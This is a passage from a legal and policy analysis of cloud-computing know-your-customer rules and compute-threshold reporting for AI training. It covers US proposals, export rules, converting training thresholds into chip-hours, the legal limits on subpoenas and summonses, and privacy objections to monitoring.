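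The bureau had a weaker answer to evasion. A provider had to form a reasonable belief about who a customer was, but good forged documents could mislead it, and a hacker who controlled an American company might never be verified at all.

The proposal apparently never became final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still described it as not enacted in March 2025. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed the 2021 order on identity checks among the steps taken under it, but noted that President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. That order was the legal basis for the reports on foreign training. The department could therefore still finalize the identity-check requirement, but it would need a new order or some other authority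 to require the reports.

### How a provider might challenge such a rule

The government would start with good legal arguments for such a rule. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency can require reports without any evidence of wrongdoing, and under *Miller*, customers have little basis to object. A published rule also would not rest on a secret interpretation of a statute, as the phone-records program did.

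Because the emergency law covers only foreign transactions, the 2024 proposal left out accounts that belonged wholly to Americans. A rule that included them would need another legal basis, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act or a new statute.

The Stored Communications Act would be an obstacle to such rules, as it is to a Defense Production Act survey, because a regulation isn't a subpoena. Providers might get around this by writing the customer's consent into their contracts, but they would then have to refuse anyone who didn't agree.

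The 2024 proposal also provided weak judicial review. Coinbase could refuse its summons and argue before a judge without first paying a penalty, but under the proposal, failing to report was a violation. After receiving a report, the bureau could ask for any further information about activities or risks that raised national security concerns, and the provider had 15 days to answer. A provider that thought the request too broad could refuse, but the same department would then propose the penalty and decide on the provider's written protest. A judge might not see the dispute until the government sued to collect. The department could have fixed this fairly easily by suspending penalties while a court considered an objection.

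### Proposals that would include American customers

Hackers need only modest computing power, so the 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of every size. Egan and Heim had suggested the reverse a few months earlier. Their scheme would ignore nearly everyone, but it would include Americans, because a dangerous model could come from an American developer as well as a foreign one. It would work as follows:

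1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer's rented chips perform. Providers already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into calculations.
2. The provider tracks each customer's running total. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold give it time to act.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company and its owners, directors and senior managers, and asks in general terms what the computing is for. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing these checks, the provider cuts off its access.
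4. The provider keeps these records and watches for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
5. The provider reports only those customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

The profile might include companies that are under US sanctions or export restrictions, have strong ties to a country of concern, or have unclear funding. It might also include anyone who asks for much more computing power than the leading models of the day typically use.

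Only this last item depends on size alone. An established American developer training a model of the usual size for its field wouldn't match the profile, so the government wouldn't receive its name. Egan and Heim also hoped the scheme would point officials toward the companies at the cutting edge. Under their reporting rule, though, the full list of those companies would stay in the providers' files, and the government would need a broader reporting duty or a class demand to get it.

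They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation developers had used to train leading 2023 models such as GPT-4, and expected it to catch only a handful of models. They also estimated that training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months, which would mean leading models needed 8 to 64 times as much computation after three years. A fixed threshold would therefore soon cover many customers, so they wanted the government to review it regularly. If an agency failed to do so, its rule would become much more intrusive than the one it had justified.

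In 2024, Heim and colleagues went further, proposing that providers keep records on domestic customers at the frontier of AI, check what those customers were doing, and refuse service to developers that broke the rules or lacked a required license. They compared these duties to those of airlines, which verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding. They also wanted the rules to cover companies that train models on their own machines, so that these companies couldn't avoid the rules by calling their use internal. A class demand can't easily reach such companies, because a company with its own data centers may not be anyone's customer.

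### Their answers on privacy, cost and customers moving abroad

Providers can measure how much computing a customer uses from its bills, without reading its code or data. But Egan and Heim acknowledged that providers can't easily verify a customer's stated purpose, and that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see what the customer is doing. They suggested using the type of chip cluster and the way its chips are connected as clues to the customer's purpose.

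The scheme would be more intrusive for the people behind the companies. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements included the home address, date of birth, nationality and government identification number of key personnel and owners. If an engineer joined the management of an AI company, several cloud providers could hold these details about them.

They acknowledged that the banking example is discouraging on cost. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check almost everyone, while a provider would have to check only the few customers who buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Customers that large usually negotiate with a sales team, which already wants to know who will pay. I expect the checks would cost each provider little and the monitoring would cost more.

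Customers could avoid the scheme by splitting their work among several providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share customer information with each other. Because competitors who do this may break antitrust law, Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what it would allow. They also pointed to cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

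There is no similar technical fix for customers moving abroad. Egan and Heim argued that the United States could act alone at first because American companies dominate cloud computing, but that the customers who cared most about privacy would gradually move to countries with looser rules. They proposed an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards and, as a last resort, refusing to export chips to countries and companies that wouldn't cooperate. Heim and colleagues added that foreign governments might hesitate to buy services from American providers that report to the US government.

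### Export rules that make chip sellers ask

The Commerce Department has since come closer to that last resort. A rule on chip sales to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, allowed licenses only if the recipient used "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule then extended customer checks to data centers around the world.

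The November rule works through chip suppliers, which need a license if they know that a data center will exceed the limit on computing power for China and certain other countries. To show that it didn't know, a supplier is expected to get and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including whether any customers have owners in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center won't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

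This rule addresses the objection about customers moving abroad better than the 2024 proposal did, because a customer who leaves an American provider for one in Malaysia will probably still be renting chips subject to the rule. Its checks are much narrower, though, because they cover a customer's ties to restricted countries, not who the largest customers are. The rule does require monthly reports from companies headquartered in the United States, which can receive chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil without the license that others need.

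Its threshold also differs from Egan and Heim's because it counts how much computing power a customer can use at once, up to about 750 H100 chips, while theirs would count the total over time. A company that rented 700 chips for two years would stay under the rule's limit but use more than 12 million chip-hours, while one that rented 10,000 chips for a day would go far over the limit but use only 240,000. A chip supplier can judge capacity more easily in advance because it knows what it is shipping, but the total is a better guide to whether a customer could have trained a large model.

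The rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data center that lost a large customer would have good reason to raise this in court.

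### What verified names add to a class demand

An agency can only get the records a company has. If a provider knows its customers only by email address and credit card, a lawful demand for its 40 largest customers might return the names of several shell companies. Under a know-your-customer rule, the same demand could reveal who owns them.

Such a rule would also define "customer" and "owner" for every provider, which could prevent drafting errors in class demands like those that caused the Canada Revenue Agency to lose its case against Shopify. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep records for two years, reducing the risk that a company would delete them before an investigator asked for them.

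But the rule would not make all of those records available to the government. Judge Spero refused to let the IRS obtain employment and wealth information that Kraken had already collected. Under the Stored Communications Act, the name of someone who owns a quarter of a corporate customer is not clearly among the basic details available by subpoena. An agency might need a court order to get that name, which would require a criminal investigation.

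Resellers would remain a weak point. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to keep their own customer records, mostly abroad, so a demand to the American provider would have produced the reseller's name but not its customers' names. The November 2026 rule may help, because some of the records are supposed to reach the chip supplier. If the supplier is in the United States, the Commerce Department could subpoena it for the customer information it had received from, for example, a data center in Malaysia.

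## A worked example: a demand for the names of the largest buyers of AI computing

Suppose an agency wants to know who could be training the most capable AI models, and it sends this demand to provider X, a company that rents out AI chips:

> Produce the name, address and ultimate owner of every customer that used at least 69 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, between December 1, 2025 and November 30, 2026, with the number and type of chips it used in each month.

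A clerk at provider X could apply this definition, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. It is less clear whether the list would contain the right companies, or what law the agency suspects them of breaking.

### Turning a training threshold into chip-hours

Rules about large AI models usually set thresholds in operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

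Bills show chips and hours, which an agency has to convert into operations. It multiplies the number of chips by the time the customer had them, each chip's peak speed, and utilization, the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes this method, which the research group uses when it can't count a model's operations from its design. *Estimation* puts utilization in large training runs at around 30 to 50 percent, because memory and network delays slow the chips.

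An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. At 40 percent utilization, it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours, which is 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

The table repeats the calculation for lower thresholds and for two newer generations of Nvidia chips. At 16-bit precision, a Blackwell chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, based on the rack speeds in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and Nvidia lists 4 × 10^15 for a Rubin chip.

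| Operations | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost on H100s | Blackwell chips for 90 days | Rubin chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 32,000 | $226 million | 12,900 | 8,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $23 million | 1,290 | 800 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | 32 | $226,000 | 13 | 8 |

The costs assume $3.26 an hour, which Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives as the median posted price in early November 2026 for H100s reserved in advance. Large buyers negotiate their own prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March. At that price, the largest run would cost about $163 million.

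A threshold of 10^23 would be nearly useless for finding the largest developers, because the list would fill up with startups and university laboratories. SemiAnalysis describes buyers looking for 64 H100s, and a customer with that many would pass 10^23 in about 45 days.

The conversion is also less exact than it looks in the table. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly twice the figure here. That works out to about 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. An agency that relied on this estimate would set its threshold at 130 million chip-hours, and a developer that used its chips more efficiently could finish the same run in well under that number.

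Numerical precision causes a bigger error. A Rubin chip can perform 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, over four times its 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI counts operations equally at either precision. At the same utilization, a developer training entirely in 8-bit could reach 10^26 operations with about 1,840 Rubin chips in 90 days. If the agency counted each Rubin hour as four H100-hours, based on the chips' 16-bit speeds, it would credit this customer with only 16 million H100-hours and leave it off the list. The provider's bills don't show which precision a customer used. The agency could lower its threshold to 16 million H100-hours, but the list would then include many more customers who had not reached 10^26 operations.

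### Customers the list would name by mistake

A customer's total computing sets an upper limit on its largest training run, as Heim and colleagues point out. Within the limits of the conversion, the agency can therefore rule out any customer below the line, at least for training on provider X's chips, but it can't conclude that a customer above the line trained a large model.

The customers most often caught by mistake would probably be those that run finished models. A company that kept 10,000 H100s busy for a year answering chatbot users' questions would use 87.6 million chip-hours and cross the threshold without training anything.

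Developers of smaller models could appear too. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use of computing, including experiments, can be two to four times that of its final training run. A company whose largest run took 2.5 × 10^25 operations could therefore look as if it had done a run of 10^26.

Climate modelers, chemists who simulate molecules, and financial firms use similar computing hardware. Few of them would spend $226 million on it in a year, so they matter much less at 10^26 than at 10^23.

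Resellers cause a different kind of error. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a very large cloud company rents a cluster from a smaller provider, then rents it to an AI developer. If provider X were the smaller provider, its records would name the large cloud company, which trained nothing with those chips, instead of the developer. SemiAnalysis had also heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

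The provider could try to remove some of these customers by looking at how they used the chips. Large training runs tend to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic outside. Software trained on records of over 3,000 computing jobs sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise a job.

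Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. Suppose provider X runs 1,000 large jobs, and 20 of them are training runs above the threshold. Software that is right 95 percent of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980. Almost three quarters of its flags would be mistakes.

### Customers the list would miss

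A developer that needs 69 million H100-hours can stay off the list by splitting its order. Suppose it rents 32,000 H100s from provider X for 30 days, then moves the partly trained model to provider Y for 30 days and to provider Z for the last 30. Each provider bills it for about 23 million chip-hours, a third of the threshold, so no provider lists it.

The agency could lower the threshold to 20 million chip-hours, but the developer could then use four providers. It would be better to consider the rate of use as well as the total, as Heim and colleagues suggest. If the agency also asked for every customer that had 10,000 H100s at once for a week or more, all three providers would have to name the developer. They would also have to name a company that rented 10,000 H100s for only one week and used about 2 percent of the original threshold.

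Splitting a run among several providers at once is harder. Training works best on chips in one place with fast connections between them, so a developer that used 3,200 chips from each of ten companies would probably lose a lot of speed. Ansari counts methods for training across distant sites among the main threats to rules based on computing power.

A lower threshold would also catch more customers than it once would have. Egan and Heim expected in 2023 that few customers would be close to the threshold, because most would use far more or far less computing. More are probably close to it now, since demand for running finished models has surged, according to SemiAnalysis, and smaller AI companies increasingly sign multi-year contracts.

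The agency would also miss every developer that owns its chips, because billing records, as Ansari notes, don't cover a company's own machines.

The largest renters would be on the list, but the agency might not need it to find them. SemiAnalysis says AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell chips or more, and it tracks a number of these deals. At the speeds in the table, the smallest of those clusters could reach 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The demand would be most useful for finding large customers that nobody has written about, but they also have the most reason to split their orders.

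The list would also get longer. Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would reach tens to hundreds by 2030, so a fixed threshold that covered a handful of developers at first would eventually cover many ordinary ones.

### Unpaid tax

Buying computing power isn't an offense, so an agency that needs grounds for suspicion has to name some other law that the buyers may have broken. The IRS could try a John Doe summons for every US customer of provider X that used more than 6.9 million H100-hours in a year. The group would be easy to identify, but the evidence against it would be weak. If the IRS had examined 20 such customers and found that 2 had underpaid their taxes, the rate would be 10 percent, far below the 50 percent that the IRS treats as a rough guide. Renting chips doesn't make a company more likely to cheat on its taxes. The Canadian judge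 raised a similar objection to a list of electricity customers.

The IRS would have a better case against people who sublet chips. Suppose provider X runs a marketplace where customers can rent out unused capacity, and X doesn't report the payments to the IRS. The IRS examines 40 sellers and finds that 24 of them (60 percent) left the income off their returns. It then asks for the names, taxpayer numbers and yearly receipts of everyone who earned at least $20,000 from subletting in any year since 2024. An eight-chip machine would bring in about that much in a month at the H100 price above.

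A judge would probably approve this summons. The group's members share a trait relevant to their taxes, the IRS has no other easy way to find them, and the summons covers only records related to the suspected violation. But the list would consist of people who rent out spare chips. A company training a large model would appear on it only by accident, and tax secrecy would limit what the IRS could tell other agencies about it.

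So a summons that would identify the largest buyers of AI computing has almost no connection to tax, and the one the IRS could justify would identify other customers instead.

### Chips rented for a restricted foreign company

The Commerce Department has a more natural reason to ask, because of its November 2026 limit on computing power for Chinese companies. A customer with 750 H100s for a full year would get slightly under 10^25 useful operations, so the limit is well below the sample demand's threshold. The department would instead ask covered data centers to name every customer that had more than 750 H100s, or the equivalent, at one time.

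The department's own powers probably don't require it to suspect these customers, but the IRS's guide is still a useful measure of how many innocent companies the demand would expose. Suppose 200 customers are above the limit and 12 of them, or 6 percent, are secretly renting for a restricted company.

The department could narrow the group by using signs of concealment. It might ask only for customers that registered less than a year before renting and that either had ownership the data center couldn't verify or had their bills paid by an unrelated company. Suppose 15 customers fit, including 9 of the 12. The rate rises to 60 percent, and the department doesn't get the names of the other 185 companies. But it misses 3 of the 12, who are likely to be the most careful.

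Chip suppliers, rather than their customers, need a license, so a customer's presence on this list might be evidence of a violation that the customer did not commit. Many of the other customers would be witnesses at most.

The department could first ask chip suppliers, which it expects to keep records of a data center's customer checks. If a supplier's file already names a customer and its owners, the department doesn't need to ask the data center for that information. It could limit its demand to customers whose files are blank or inconsistent, and to their names, owners, payers and the largest number of chips they had at once. It would not need to look at what they were computing.

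### A training run that nobody reported

A demand based on size makes the most sense when the law depends on size. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Act applies to developers that put their models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent way to check that they have disclosed every relevant run. Billing records could give the EU a way to check.

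American law offers much less. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs, and no federal duty has replaced that one. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it mostly requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. A developer wouldn't break the law just by training such a model without telling the state.

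Suppose a European authority asks provider X to name every customer that used more than 6.9 million H100-hours in a year, and 50 customers qualify. Thirty of them run finished models, do scientific computing or resell computing time. The other 20 trained models using more than 10^25 operations, and 14 of those have notified the Commission. Of the 6 that haven't, 2 don't offer their models in the EU, so 4 of the 50 named customers, or 8 percent, are violators.

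The authority could leave out the 14 developers it already knows about, but that would raise the rate only to 11 percent. Size is relevant to this law in a way that it isn't to tax, but it is still weak evidence that a particular customer broke the law.

The Act lets the Commission request information from a model's developer, but doesn't clearly let the Commission demand customer lists from the company that rented out the chips. For that, the Commission might need a new law or the help of a national authority with broader powers. The US Commerce Department has broad powers to request information, but American developers have no general duty that a list of large renters would help it enforce.

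### Asking for names last

The European authority could reduce the number of innocent companies it exposes by leaving the names until the end, as investigators did with Google's location data. A judge would approve the rules for each step in advance, so that investigators couldn't choose whom to pursue as they went along. The demand might work as follows:

1. Provider X preserves its records and gives each customer above 6.9 million H100-hours a code number. It hands over a table showing, for each code, the chip-hours used each month, the largest number of connected chips, the longest period of continuous use and whether the customer is a reseller.
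2. The authority keeps only customers that had at least 1,000 H100s, or the equivalent, connected and in steady use for 30 days or more.
3. The authority gives provider X the list of developers that have already notified the Commission. Provider X removes them without revealing which codes were theirs.
4. Provider X tells the remaining customers about the demand, and they have two weeks to object under their code numbers.
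5. Provider X hands over the names, addresses and ultimate owners of those that remain. If the authority wants anything more, it has to make a separate demand that names the customer.

Suppose the second step keeps all 20 developers and 4 of the other 30 customers. Removing the 14 that have notified leaves 10, of which 4 are violators. The authority gets 10 names instead of 50, and the share of violators among them rises from 8 to 40 percent. That is still below the IRS's guide, but the authority exposes 6 companies that broke no rule instead of 46.

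A large reseller might fail the test in the second step because its customers share the chips, so the authority would have to ask the reseller to apply the same steps to those customers.

The code numbers would protect the largest customers least. Anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which company had 48,000 connected Blackwell chips, so provider X should report ranges instead of exact figures. A determined developer could also interrupt its training so that its chip use doesn't look steady. Heim and colleagues think customers could disguise their use of a cluster this way, probably with some loss of speed, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data.

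The same procedure would be awkward in the United States, because the Stored Communications Act probably requires a court order to obtain a single customer's chip-hours, even if the customer is identified only by a code number.

### Lisa Lu's objections to monitoring

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, accepts that the government can probably require providers to report how much computing a customer buys, but she objects to making providers look at what customers do with it.

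Lu's privacy argument starts with the security tools that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. Customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys, and they can use confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while chips are processing it. Lu argues that a customer who uses these tools can reasonably expect privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase. Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption alone can't create a right to privacy, since writing in a foreign language doesn't. Lu cites commentators who answer that other people can learn a language but can't guess a key. The *Chatrie* ruling, which came after her article, supports her argument about stored files.

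Lu also warns that a provider could become an agent of the government. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it applies if the government makes the company search. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies are not government agents when they choose to scan for images of child sexual abuse, even though the law requires them to report what they find. Lu concludes that a duty to report what a provider already knows is much safer than a duty to search. The steps above mostly avoid the problem, because provider X would sort figures it keeps for billing and maintenance. Requiring it to open customers' files to see what they were training would raise Lu's concern.

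Lu's other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose undisputed facts if the burden is reasonable. Names, payment details and chip-hours should pass that test. A provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers probably would not, since it is a judgment the provider may be unable to make. The 2024 proposal on foreign training runs came close to requiring such an opinion.

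Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, because encryption expresses the company's commitment to privacy. Apple fought an order of this kind over an iPhone in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never settled the question. The compelled-speech argument is the least convincing part of the article. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and by Lu's reasoning almost any security feature that a company advertises could count as speech. Her argument that such an order would expose far too many customers is stronger, and it doesn't depend on treating encryption as speech.

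Lu recommends that governments limit themselves to usage figures and transaction records, which are all that the sample demands above cover. She admits that the facts that are easiest to measure may not be the best indicators of danger. Egan and Heim similarly concede that some specialized models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need little computing power, so a list of large buyers would not identify their developers.

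The usual reply to privacy objections is that a company's bills reveal very little about anyone's private life. Heim and colleagues make a version of this point, because their proposal mostly concerns a small number of companies. The reply is good at 10^26 operations, where the customers are companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but weaker at 10^23, where a customer could be a few researchers with a grant and the bill might be in one person's name.

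Companies have a separate interest in keeping their bills secret. A competitor could tell from monthly chip-hours when a developer started training its next model and roughly how large it would be. Customers would have to rely mainly on rules about what the agency may do with that information, such as the confidentiality rule for Defense Production Act surveys.
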